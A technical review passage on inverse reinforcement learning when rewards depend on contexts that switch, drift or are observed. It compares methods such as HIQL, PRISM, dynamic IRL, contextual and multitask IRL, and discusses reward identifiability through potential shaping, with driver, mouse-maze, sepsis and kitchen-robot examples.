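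A more serious problem is that, in the experiments with discrete states, the network's input φᵢ consists of the current state and the current action, so the network already has the choice that the model is supposed to explain. Suppose the driver tosses a coin at every junction, and the model has one reward that favours the fast road 90% of the time and another that favours the safe road equally often. The network starts with even weights. When the driver takes the fast road, the E-step gives the "fast" context a probability of 90%, and the network learns to give it 90% whenever the action is "fast". The next E-step raises this to 99%. The model ends up giving a probability of almost 0.9 to whichever road the driver takes, so its probabilities for the two roads add up to nearly 1.8. A likelihood computed from these weights would show a loss of about 0.11 per toss, but predictions of a fair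 coin made without seeing the toss cannot average less than 0.693. Feeding the network the previous action instead of the current one would remove the problem. Penalties on rapid changes in the weights also counteract it, but Sheng and colleagues set these to zero in every experiment except the mouse maze.

### The frustration gridworld

Sheng and colleagues built a test in which memory should matter. On a five-by-five grid, a simulated expert either heads for a goal in one corner or gives up and returns to its starting corner. A hidden counter tracks how many barriers the expert has met since its last switch, and the probability of switching is 0.15 times that count, up to a maximum of 0.9. They generated 1,024 demonstrations and fitted each model five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time.

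PRISM gave the held-out demonstrations the highest likelihood, with HIQL close behind. The table shows how much value, measured by the true reward and averaged over the squares, an agent would lose by following the recovered policy instead of the expert's.

| Model | Number of rewards | Error under "goal" | Error under "abandon" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
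| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| HIQL's method with one reward | 1 | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1 | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues report that PRISM had the lowest error under both rewards, but the single-reward version of HIQL's method did slightly better than HIQL on "goal", so the benefit of a second reward appears only on "abandon". This benefit is clearer from the starting square, where the errors were 6.0 for PRISM, 6.8 for HIQL and 9.2 for the single reward. PRISM's lead over HIQL is small compared with the variation between fits, even though the grid was designed to make a Markov chain fail.

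The comparison also leaves out SWIRL. HIQL's chain doesn't account for barriers, so the grid tests both whether switching depends on place and whether it depends on a running count. Including SWIRL, which could represent the barriers but not the count, would have separated the two questions.

### Weights that drift

All these models assume that a context starts and stops abruptly. In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, made the opposite assumption. Their reward at step t is a blend of K "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every state:

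rₜ(s) = Σₖ hₖ(t) uₖ(s)

Here uₖ is a goal map, such as "water" or "home", and hₖ(t) is its weight at step t. Each weight follows a random walk, changing at each step by a small random amount with variance σ². A thirsty animal's "water" weight can then fall gradually as it drinks.

The blend keeps the number of parameters manageable. A separate reward for each of 25 squares at each of 50 steps would take 1,250 parameters, while two maps and their weights take 150. The fitting method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, holding the other fixed each time. On 200 simulated demonstrations with drifting weights, it recovered both accurately, although a model with three maps predicted held-out data as well as one with the correct two.

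The weights depend on the time step but not on the demonstration, so every demonstration has to follow the same timetable. Ke and colleagues object that the method therefore needs demonstrations that are very similar or already grouped. It can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose ten drivers each drop off a child and immediately start hurrying, the first driver after one junction, the second after two, and so on. The share of drivers in a hurry rises by 10 percentage points at each junction, and the shared weight on speed rises gradually with it.

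Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL with dynamic IRL on an earlier version of the barrier grid, where the expert switched abruptly with a fixed 30% chance at each barrier. HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better, and varying σ from 0.01 to 10 did little to help dynamic IRL. But HIQL's method also did better when both models had only one reward, so part of its advantage does not come from modelling the switches. Dynamic IRL at its best σ recovered the "goal" policy better than HIQL (an error of 2.97 against 5.58) but did worse on "abandon". Zhu and colleagues also fitted HIQL from ten random starts and kept the fit that scored best on the test data, which gives HIQL a small unfair advantage.

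### Planning as if the context would never end

HIQL, SWIRL, PRISM and the 2015 model all solve a separate planning problem for each context k:

Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ · E[Vₖ(s′)]

The value of the next state, Vₖ, comes from the same reward, as if context k would last for ever. An agent that foresaw its own switches would average over the contexts that might come next:

Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ · E[Σⱼ Λₖⱼ Vⱼ(s′)]

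Dynamic IRL also assumes that at every step the agent plans as if the current reward were permanent, even though the reward changes constantly.

Suppose that at the last junction before school, the safe road is better for the child by 3 units, but it leaves the car on the wrong side of town for work, a loss of 2 units once the child is out of the car. A driver who thinks ahead prefers the safe road by 3 − 2 = 1 unit (ignoring discounting) and takes it 73% of the time. A model that assumes the school run never ends includes the loss at work in the school-run reward, so it estimates that the driver values the child's safety at 1 unit instead of 3. On a day off, the driver takes the safe road 95% of the time, but the model still predicts 73%.

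The leak is largest when contexts are short compared with how far ahead the agent plans. For the mouse maze, Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the modeled mouse plans about 100 steps ahead. HIQL starts with a 95% chance that a context continues at each step, so contexts last 20 steps on average. At these values, the model describes a mouse that plans far past the end of its current goal but never expects that goal to end.

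Nguyen and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the triggers for a switch, such as a new toll or the speed of traffic, are often unknown until the agent reaches them, so the agent can't include them in its plans. Instead, it computes one policy per reward in advance and changes policy when the trigger appears. This is reasonable for a toll that surprises the driver, but less so for a parent who knows when the school run will end. Nguyen and colleagues also note that if the agent could plan with its own switching rule, the problem would reduce to ordinary IRL with a single reward function that combines the separate ones. The context would then be part of the state, like the car's position.

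### How the models keep switches rare

The second shared assumption is that contexts last. Suppose the driver takes the safe road at every junction except the third of five. Whether the model reads the odd choice as a slip or as a brief change of goal depends almost entirely on how likely it thinks a context is to continue:

| Chance of keeping the context at each junction | Probability of "late" at the third junction |
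| --- | --- |
| 95% | 4% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 90% |

The driver's choices are the same in every row. HIQL uses the data to estimate the chance of continuing, but EM can stop at a local optimum, so the starting value of 0.95 may still affect the answer. Ke and colleagues don't add a preference for long contexts, and credit their longer segments to state-dependent switching. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the preference explicit by looking for rewards that explain the behaviour with as few switches as possible.

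PRISM has no Markov chain to make switches rare, so on the mouse maze Sheng and colleagues add two penalties to the network's training loss. One is proportional to the change in the weights between steps, and the other to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With their settings, a sharp switch, from 99% confidence in one context to 99% in another, adds about 8.8 to the loss. HIQL starts with a 95% chance of staying in the same context, so switching instead of staying lowers the log-probability by ln 19, or about 2.9. On this logarithmic scale, PRISM's penalty for a sharp switch is about three times as large.

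Long, tidy segments are therefore poor evidence that an agent has lasting goals, since the penalties would tend to produce them anyway. Switches that lined up with an event outside the model's input, such as the time the school doors open, would be stronger evidence. Visits to the water port don't meet that condition for PRISM, because the port is one of the locations in the network's input.

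## How does a reward depend on a situation the learner can see?

If the driver's car records whether the child seat is occupied and how late the trip started, the learner can see the context and only has to infer how the reward depends on it.

Because no two hospital patients are alike, Belogolovsky and colleagues cannot fit a separate reward to each situation. They use a contextual Markov decision process, a rule that assigns a whole decision process to every context c. The states, actions and discount factor stay the same, while the transition probabilities and the reward may change with c. The context itself does not change during a demonstration. In the linear case the reward is

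r_c(s) = cᵀ W φ(s)

where c has d entries, φ(s) lists k features of the state, and W, the matrix that turns contexts into feature weights, has d rows and k columns. In their analysis the entries of c are shares that add up to one. Each row of W then holds the feature weights for one pure context, and every other context gets a weighted average of the rows.

### Estimating the matrix

Let μ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. The algorithm guesses W, finds the best policy for context c under that guess, and compares its totals with the expert's. The loss is the average over contexts of

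cᵀ W (μ_model − μ_expert)

The loss is never negative, because the model's policy is the best one under the guessed reward. It is zero when the expert's behaviour is also optimal under that reward in every context. To reduce the loss, the algorithm subtracts αc(μ_model − μ_expert)ᵀ from W, where α is a small positive number.

Suppose the driver's context has two entries, "late" and "child aboard", and the features record which road the driver took. On a school run, c = (0, 1). If the current W favours the fast road and the driver takes the safe one, the difference in feature totals is (1, −1). The update lowers the "child" row's weight on the fast road and raises its weight on the safe road, each by α. The "late" row does not change because its entry in c is zero. On a trip with c = (0.5, 0.5), the same difference would change both rows by half as much.

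The loss is convex in W, so it has no poor local minima like those where EM can get stuck. A matrix of zeros is a global minimum but a useless solution, and the algorithm avoids it by rescaling W to a fixed length after every step. W has d × k entries regardless of how many contexts the data contain, and Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that one demonstration per context is enough to learn it. They assume that the expert always acts optimally, which is a stricter assumption than Boltzmann choice.

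### A context that nobody demonstrated

For a new context, the learner multiplies c by W and plans with the resulting weights. Suppose the two rows give reward gaps of +2.20 for late trips and −2.20 for school runs, and the driver is now late with a child aboard. With c = (0.5, 0.5), the learner predicts a gap of 0, so it predicts that the driver will take each road half the time. But many parents would put the child first however late they were. The prediction comes entirely from the assumption that the two influences average out, which demonstrations from the two pure contexts cannot test.

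That assumption failed on real data. Belogolovsky and colleagues used the hospital records of 14,591 sepsis patients, with seven context variables including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. They predicted which of five dose ranges of a blood-pressure drug the clinicians chose every four hours. On held-out patients, the linear model matched 45% of the choices. Replacing W with a neural network raised the match to 84%, while a network that copied the clinicians' actions without inferring a reward matched 73%.

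The researchers conclude that physicians personalise treatment by context, since their network also beat two methods that others had run on similar data (80% and 79%). But the copying network received the context too, and the other two methods differed in more than their use of context. A more direct test would remove the seven variables from the same model and measure how far its accuracy fell. Their model also lets patients respond differently to the drug, so age could change the dose without changing what the physician wants.

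### Borrowing from other contexts

W shares information between contexts through their descriptions. When the contexts have only names, such as "commute" and "school run", a model can share information by assuming that their rewards are similar. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a hierarchical prior, which treats each task's reward as a draw from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution from all the demonstrations together. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, the prior's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while a model that assumed one reward for all tasks slowly got worse. They drew the simulated rewards from a hierarchy of the same form, so the prior was correct.

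A simpler version adds a penalty to ordinary IRL. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the weights θᵢ for context i to maximise

log-likelihood of context i's demonstrations − (λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of the weights over all contexts. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄, and a larger λ means a narrower prior. The result is partial pooling, which lies between one reward for everything and a separate reward for each context.

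Suppose λ = 1 and the driver's many kinds of trip have an average gap of 1.5 in favour of the fast road. Trips to the gym match this average, with a true gap of 1.5, but school runs have a true gap of −2.20. The table shows the probability of taking the fast road.

| Trip | Fast choices recorded | Truth | Separate fit | Partially pooled fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gym | 3 of 3 | 82% | 100% | 87% |
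| School | 0 of 3 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| School | 3 of 30 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| School | 30 of 300 | 10% | 10% | 11% |

For the gym, the separate fit gives an infinite reward gap from only three trips, and pulling it toward the average corrects this. For the school run, the same correction makes a driver who took the safe road every time look indifferent between the roads. With λ = 1, the prior puts most gaps within about 1 of the average, and the school run's gap is 3.7 below it. More data correct this error because each trip adds to the likelihood but not to the penalty.

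So partial pooling helps when the average is closer to a context's true reward than an estimate from a few demonstrations would be. It is most dangerous for contexts that are both rare and unusual, such as emergencies, because there are few demonstrations to offset the pull towards the average. An analyst who knows what makes a context unusual can reduce the danger by pulling its estimate towards similar contexts instead, such as other trips with a child aboard.

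Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on a nine-by-nine grid containing gold, silver and lava. Reward A was positive for silver and neutral for gold, B was the reverse, and A+B was positive for both. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations of two of the rewards and between 1 and 100 of the third. With the penalty, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two demonstrations of the third reward. Without the other contexts, it needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run. Pooling all the demonstrations under one reward worked for A+B, where going after either metal is nearly as good, but the learner then never earned a positive score on A or B.

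The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered when data were scarce. Results varied widely between runs at λ = 0.01 and, more surprisingly, at λ = 1, where the researchers suspect that the learner depended too much on the other contexts. They used the best of the three values, 0.1, for the comparison above. After 20 demonstrations, all three values worked well.

### Learning what contexts have in common

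Penalising differences between weights makes less sense for neural networks, where a small change in one weight can alter the reward greatly and a large change in another can barely affect it. An alternative is meta-learning, which uses earlier tasks to speed up learning a new one. Gleave and Habryka tried it on a simulated car between two hills, each with a flag. The colour of the correct flag was fixed, but its side changed at random. The underlying IRL method could not reliably solve even one such task after 100 demonstrations, so meta-learning had no working method to build on.

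*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) had more success by giving the reward an extra input. One network takes a demonstration and outputs a code m, and another computes the reward from the state, the action and m. As with InfoGAIL's latent code, training favours behaviour that reveals m. The demonstrations need no labels. After training, the networks can infer a code, and therefore a reward, from a single demonstration of a new goal.

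Yu and colleagues then showed the learner one demonstration of a new goal in a maze, moved the barrier to the other side, and trained a fresh policy on the inferred reward. This policy scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. Policies that imitated the demonstrations scored about −29 because they still headed for the old gap. A policy trained on a reward learned without a code also scored −29, which the researchers attribute to that reward being an average over the goals. When the environment stayed the same, imitation did about as well as their method, so the inferred reward helped mainly when the learner had to reach the same goal by a different route.

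The code comes from behaviour, unlike the car's record of the child seat, so the model cannot predict what someone will want in a new situation until it has data on how they act there. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a more general version of the framework, in which the code can change the transition probabilities and starting states as well as the reward.

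### Fixed preferences and changing salience

All these methods let the context change the reward itself. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes only how much each feature matters, which they call its salience. Their example is a kitchen robot that may pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person values safety over speed in both cases, but the heat determines how much distance from the stove matters for safety.

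They write the reward as

r(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

where φᵢ is an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, and φ′ᵢ is a calibrated feature, a small neural network that adjusts φᵢ using the rest of the state. When the stove is off, φ′ᵢ should give every distance the same value. The weights θᵢ do not depend on the context. Nobody tells the network which parts of the state count as context, so it has to learn that the stove's heat matters here and the cup's fullness does not.

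To learn the calibrated features, the learner shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. A robot holding an empty mug near a laptop respects that distance better than one holding a full mug in the same place. The person can also answer that the states are equal, which teaches the network where a feature stops mattering. The probability of each answer follows the Boltzmann formula, with the calibrated feature in place of Q. The learner then freezes these features and fits θ to the person's answers about which of two states they prefer.

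The researchers tested this with simulated people and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each set-up had three features and two sources of context, such as the cup's fullness and the stove's heat. They compared their method with a network trained on the preferences of up to 50 simulated people, using the same number of questions in the preparatory stage. The table shows how often each method ranked new pairs of states correctly after five and ten preference questions about a new reward, when the context affected all three features.

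| Object | Calibrated, 5 questions | Best comparison, 5 questions | Calibrated, 10 questions | Best comparison, 10 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | 81% | 74% | 85% | 77% |
| Cup | 81% | 71% | 82% | 73% |
| Utensil | 79% | 75% | 82% | 78% |

When the context affected only one feature, the lead was between 5 and 15 percentage points. But the method was given the affected feature in advance and used all its preparatory questions on it, while the comparison network had to learn which feature it was. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report reaching the same accuracy with a tenth of the preference questions, not counting the preparatory stage, which took 100 questions for one affected feature and 300 for three. More importantly, they built the simulated people from calibrated features with fixed weights, so the simulations measure how much data the assumption saves when it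 is true.

They also ran a study with 12 people, aged 22 to 65. Each answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and another 100 about how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They then inspected four unlabelled models, trained on 0, 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, and rated how well each captured their preferences on a scale from 4 to 28. The average ratings were 12.3, 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. Every trained model scored higher than the untrained one by a statistically significant margin. The model trained on 50 answers also scored higher than the one trained on 25, but the last 50 answers added little.

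Before answering, the participants described their preferences in their own words. Seven gave the same general rule, that the robot should stay further from the stove when the stove is hotter, and the other five each gave a variation. One wanted a fixed circle around the stove, and another wanted an exception when the robot was holding a spatula. The number who agreed is uncertain because a single reviewer grouped the answers and put the vaguer ones together.

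The study shows that people can teach a robot how context should affect a feature, and that they differ on what that effect should be. It does not show that their underlying preferences stayed fixed. Participants rated pictures of the learned features, and the study ended before fitting θ. The instructions also told participants which part of the context to think about.

### Telling the two readings apart

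The same choices could come from separate rewards for separate situations. Suppose a person's choices imply a weight of 2 on distance from a hot stove and 0 on distance from a cold one. This could be a fixed weight of 2 multiplied by a salience of 1 or 0, or it could be two different weights. Calibrated features are even more flexible because each φ′ᵢ takes the whole state as input. A single one could reproduce any bounded reward, including that of someone who avoids the stove in summer and stands next to it in winter. So for one person doing one task, we can't tell from a good fit whether the preference is stable.

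The interpretation that values are stable can be tested only when the same salience must apply to several tasks. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) studies a strict version in which the features change between periods, the learner knows them, and a single weight vector applies throughout. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues have to learn the features, but they also claim that context affects salience in the same way for every task.

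This gives a prediction about trade-offs. Suppose a person will accept 2 extra seconds for a robot carrying a mug to stay 10 centimetres further from a warm stove, and 6 seconds if the stove is hot. When the robot is carrying a pan, the same person will accept 1 second for a warm stove. If heat changes only salience, the person should accept three times as long for a hot stove, or 3 seconds. Separate rewards would allow any number. Trade-offs are a better test than raw weights because choices do not determine the overall scale of a reward, and the ratio between two features' weights does not depend on that scale.

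Several people would have to do several tasks in the same set of contexts, with some combinations of task and context held back for prediction. A model with fixed preferences has fewer parameters, so it may predict better after ten questions even if preferences change with context, just as partial pooling can help when contexts differ slightly. In that case, a model with separate rewards should eventually predict better as more questions are added. The analyst would also have to list what counts as context before seeing the answers. Otherwise the analyst could explain away any failed prediction of the salience model by adding to the context, as adding the object in the robot's hand would explain the spatula exception.

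## What does behaviour settle about each context's reward, even with unlimited data?

Suppose the analyst knows the context of every demonstration, the environment's dynamics and the discount factor, and has enough data to know the agent's exact choice probabilities in each context. Each context is then a separate IRL problem, and none has a unique solution.

### Many rewards for one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the solutions for a Boltzmann-rational agent. Choose any function v that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes the observed policy π optimal and makes v(s) the value of being in state s. With β = 1, it is

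r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries. The policy gives only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because they sum to one, so n degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined. The mouse labyrinth has 127 nodes with four moves at each, so behaviour provides 381 constraints on the 508 reward entries in each context and leaves 127 degrees of freedom.

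Any two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ by potential shaping:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. Kang credits the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002, and gives a short proof. Shaping raises the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), because the deduction γE[Φ(s′)] cancels the bonus waiting in the next state. Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between actions in the same state, so the probabilities do not move.

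In a simple example, a mouse can be at a nest or a water port, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At each step the mouse can stay or go to the other place. The table shows three rewards.

| Choice | Pleasant port | Rewarding trip | Rewarding stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the nest, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| At the nest, go to the port | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| At the port, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| At the port, leave | 1 | −9 | 0 |

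Setting Φ to −10 at the port and 0 at the nest turns the "pleasant port" column into the "rewarding trip" column. For "rewarding stay", Φ is −5.26 at the port and −4.74 at the nest. Under all three, the mouse chooses the port at 71% of steps, by going there or by staying. Yet "pleasant port" describes a mouse that enjoys the port, "rewarding trip" one that cares about the journey, and "rewarding stay" one that dislikes lingering in the nest. The 9 in "rewarding trip" does not indicate a stronger motive than the 1 in "pleasant port", and more data would only make the estimate of 71% more precise.

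Restricting the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. If the reward may depend only on the place, "pleasant port" is the only column that qualifies, and it is determined up to an added constant. Kang gives the general condition that only a constant potential produces a shaping term that depends on the state alone. This holds here because the two actions lead to different places. The restriction is partly testable. A reward on places makes this mouse equally likely to choose the port from either place, so no such reward fits a mouse that goes to the port 71% of the time but stays there 90% of the time. If the mouse passes this test, the other two columns still fit its behaviour equally well.

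### Comparing two contexts

Suppose a mouse behaves identically in the morning and the evening, but an analyst who fits a separate reward to each set of recordings gets "pleasant port" for the morning and "rewarding trip" for the evening. The mouse would then seem to have changed what it wants. Nothing in the data would lead a mixture model to separate two contexts with the same policy, however. A more likely problem is that two contexts differ at a few nodes of a maze but their fitted rewards differ at every node, because each fit includes a different potential.

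Putting both rewards into a standard form before comparing them solves this problem. Econometricians, as Kang explains, pick an anchor action in every state and shape the reward so that this action earns zero. If staying is the anchor, "pleasant port" and "rewarding stay" both become "rewarding trip", and the apparent difference between morning and evening disappears. The distance that Mone and colleagues used to score their learned rewards serves the same purpose, since it ignores potential shaping.

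A standard form shows whether two contexts differ in anything that affects choices, but not where the difference lies. Suppose the port is really worth 0.5 per step in the evening instead of 1. The contexts then differ in what the mouse gets from travelling (4.5 against 9) if staying is the anchor, but in what it gets from staying put (0.24 against 0.47) if moving is the anchor. A map of where a mouse's values changed therefore depends partly on which anchor the analyst chose.

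Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not limit which preferences the model can represent, which is right as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose the experimenter fits a trapdoor that returns the mouse to the nest one step after it reaches the port, whatever it does there. A mouse with the "pleasant port" reward would now set out from the nest 64% of the time. Under "rewarding trip", the same reward in its anchored form, it would set out 99% of the time, because it collects 9 for each trip and never has to choose to leave. In some applications the anchor is a known fact. For example, in a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification. For the mouse, the anchor is a convention, because nobody knows what staying put is worth to it.

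The trapdoor separates the two rewards because the 9 and the −9 are attached to the mouse's choices. If they were attached to actually arriving and leaving, the trapdoor would subtract 9 from the mouse's reward each time, and the two rewards would still agree. Cao and colleagues point to the original 1999 result on shaping, which shows that a potential tied to the state the agent really reaches preserves the best behaviour under any dynamics. But in recordings from one environment, we can't distinguish a reward for choosing to go from a reward for arriving.

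Most methods pick one reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set, and reporting that loss. If the loss is large, the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the intended use. For example, any column of the table is good enough for imitating the mouse in its old cage, but not for planning for the trapdoor.

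### A reward that may change at every step

The freedom grows when the reward can change during a demonstration. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, starts from the time-varying form of the formula above:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) − γ · E[v_{t+1}(s′)] + v_t(s)

Here π_t is the policy at step t, and v_t can be any function of the state, except that v is zero after the last step. There are now n free numbers at every step.

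Setting v to zero everywhere leaves r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s). At the last step, Q equals log π. The value of each state is the log of the sum of exp Q, which is log 1 = 0 because the action probabilities sum to 1. The future value at the step before is then zero, so Q again equals log π, and the same argument applies at every earlier step. Every time-varying policy that gives each action some probability is therefore optimal for some time-varying reward.

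Suppose a driver chooses roads by rolling loaded dice that pick the fast road 90% of the time at the first junction, 10% at the second and 50% at the third. The reward log π_t has gaps of 2.20, −2.20 and 0 in favour of the fast road, and it reproduces these percentages exactly. The same construction would fit any other three percentages, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the driver wanted anything, and it implies nothing about a fourth junction.

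Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of policies (times a constant), then IRL over those rewards is the same problem as fitting the policies directly by maximum likelihood, with any amount of data. This also covers a model with K contexts, since any K policies are optimal for K rewards of the form log π. A recovered reward therefore provides information beyond the policy only because of some restriction the analyst has imposed on the reward.

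### The fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues pick a reward sequence with the fewest switches among those that reproduce the policy. Their agent takes its later rewards into account at every step, unlike the switching models that plan as if the current context would never end.

Their algorithm works backwards from the end of a demonstration. Suppose the demonstration has 50 steps, numbered 0 to 49. The algorithm takes a final stretch, such as steps 25 to 49, and checks whether a single reward can satisfy the formula at every step in it. The formula is linear in r and v, so the check is a matter of solving a system of linear equations. If there is a solution, the algorithm tries an earlier start, and if not, a later one, halving the range of possible starts each time. Say the longest final stretch that works begins at step 31. The algorithm stores its reward and the values v at step 31, then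 finds the longest stretch that ends at step 30, and repeats this until it reaches step 0.

Unlike many greedy procedures, this one finds a solution with the fewest possible switches. In any solution, the last switch must come at step 31 or later, because otherwise one reward would cover steps 30 to 49, which the search has already ruled out. The stretch before that switch therefore ends no earlier than the algorithm's. If it also started earlier, it would contain a stretch that the search had ruled out. The same argument applies to each earlier stretch, so no solution can reach step 0 with fewer switches. Other solutions with the same number of switches may place them later, since the algorithm puts each one as early as it can.

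This argument has a weak point. Whether a single reward fits a stretch seems to depend on the values that follow it, and these depend on which of many possible rewards the algorithm picked for the later stretch. Potential shaping settles the matter. If the values after the stretch change by δ(s), adding δ(s) − γE[δ(s′)] to the reward at every step of the stretch absorbs the change, and the reward is still constant. (The printed proof adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would itself be a switch. With the adjustment made at every step, the theorem holds.)

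Keeping the reward constant within a stretch also narrows down what it could be. Cao and colleagues prove that if a task ends at a known time with a known final payoff, behaviour usually determines a constant reward up to an added constant, because the agent acts differently as the end approaches. On its last step, a mouse with the "pleasant port" reward gains nothing by setting out from the nest and does so half the time, while a mouse with the "rewarding trip" reward sets out almost every time. The theorem requires that the agent can reach every state in some common number of steps and that its possible routes are varied enough. On a chessboard where every move leads from a black square to a white one or back, the agent can't change how much time it spends on each colour, so its behaviour can't show whether it prefers black.

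### How much data the fewest-switches method needs

With real data, the analyst can only estimate the probabilities, and sampling noise makes the estimated policy vary slightly from step to step. In the exact method, these differences would appear as changes in reward. Shehab and colleagues therefore put an error band around each estimated log-probability and accept any reward whose policy stays inside the bands.

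They tested this on a five-by-five grid with random wind, 50 steps and five planted switches. Each switch raised every entry of the reward by a random amount, up to 0.1 for the smallest changes and 0.4 for the largest. The table gives averages over ten random rewards. The adjusted Rand index here compares the recovered stretches of constant reward with the true ones.

| Demonstrations | Adjusted Rand index | Switches found |
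| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

Eight million demonstrations contain 400 million choices. The ten mice in the labyrinth would have made about 250,000 if each had made one choice a second for seven hours. The method needs so much data because it estimates a separate probability for each action on each square at each step. If 200,000 demonstrations were spread evenly over the grid, an action with a probability of 20% would have a band of about ±0.14 around its log probability, which can hide many of the planted changes. With eight million, the band would shrink to ±0.02.

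With too little data the method finds too few switches, whereas a mixture model with spare clusters can find contexts that don't exist. Shehab and colleagues report that their method never found more switches than there were. This is expected, because the true rewards are a candidate whenever every confidence band contains the true value. But the chance that every band does so can be well below 99.99%, because the confidence level they chose applies to each of 6,250 probabilities separately.

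They also tried restricting the reward at every step to a weighted sum of a few unknown features. The algorithm looks for a sequence of rewards that uses the fewest features possible, with a convex approximation because the exact problem is hard. On the same grid, a simulated agent's interest in a home square and a water square drifted over time. The researchers learned rewards there and used them to predict the agent's behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

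| Source of the predictions | Barriers | Sticky squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| The old grid's policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The few-features reward came close to the true one on both grids. The constant reward predicted worse than repeating the old policy on both grids, and dynamic IRL did so on the grid with barriers. A reward inferred with the wrong restriction can therefore be less useful in a new environment than no reward at all. The comparison with dynamic IRL is not quite even, because that method could not handle as many demonstrations.

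### Watching one reward in two environments

A mouse observed both with and without the trapdoor supplies the missing information. If the same reward is in force in both cages, two versions of the basic formula must give the same answer:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ · E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ · E₂[v₂(s′)]

The subscripts mark the cage, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, either no shared reward exists or the two policies determine it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous only if one potential under the old dynamics and another under the new dynamics change it in exactly the same way, ignoring changes that only add a constant.

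Watching the mouse both with and without the trapdoor determines its rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which no amount of data from one cage could do. With the trapdoor, staying at the port and leaving it have the same consequence, so any shaping there changes both rewards by the same amount. Without the trapdoor, shaping changes both by the same amount only if the potential is equal at the port and the nest. Only constant potentials therefore fit the behaviour in both cages.

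Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to test the condition. They stack the equations for all actions into one matrix with 2n columns, one for each unknown value. The policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. On a grid of 100 squares, the matrix had this rank when moves went astray with a probability of 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and also when only the discount factor differed. But small errors can change the rank, so an analyst who has estimated the dynamics needs the matrix to pass with a margin. Cao and colleagues warn that if it passes narrowly, small errors in the policies can lead to large errors in the reward.

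Some features of a reward stay hidden however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A driver might be happier on sunny days, but the driver's choices cannot reveal this because they don't affect the weather. Many contexts are also outside the agent's control. If school days occur regardless of what the driver does, adding 5 to every reward on school days does not change the driver's behaviour. The driver's choices can therefore show what the driver prefers on a school day, but not whether the driver prefers school days to other days.

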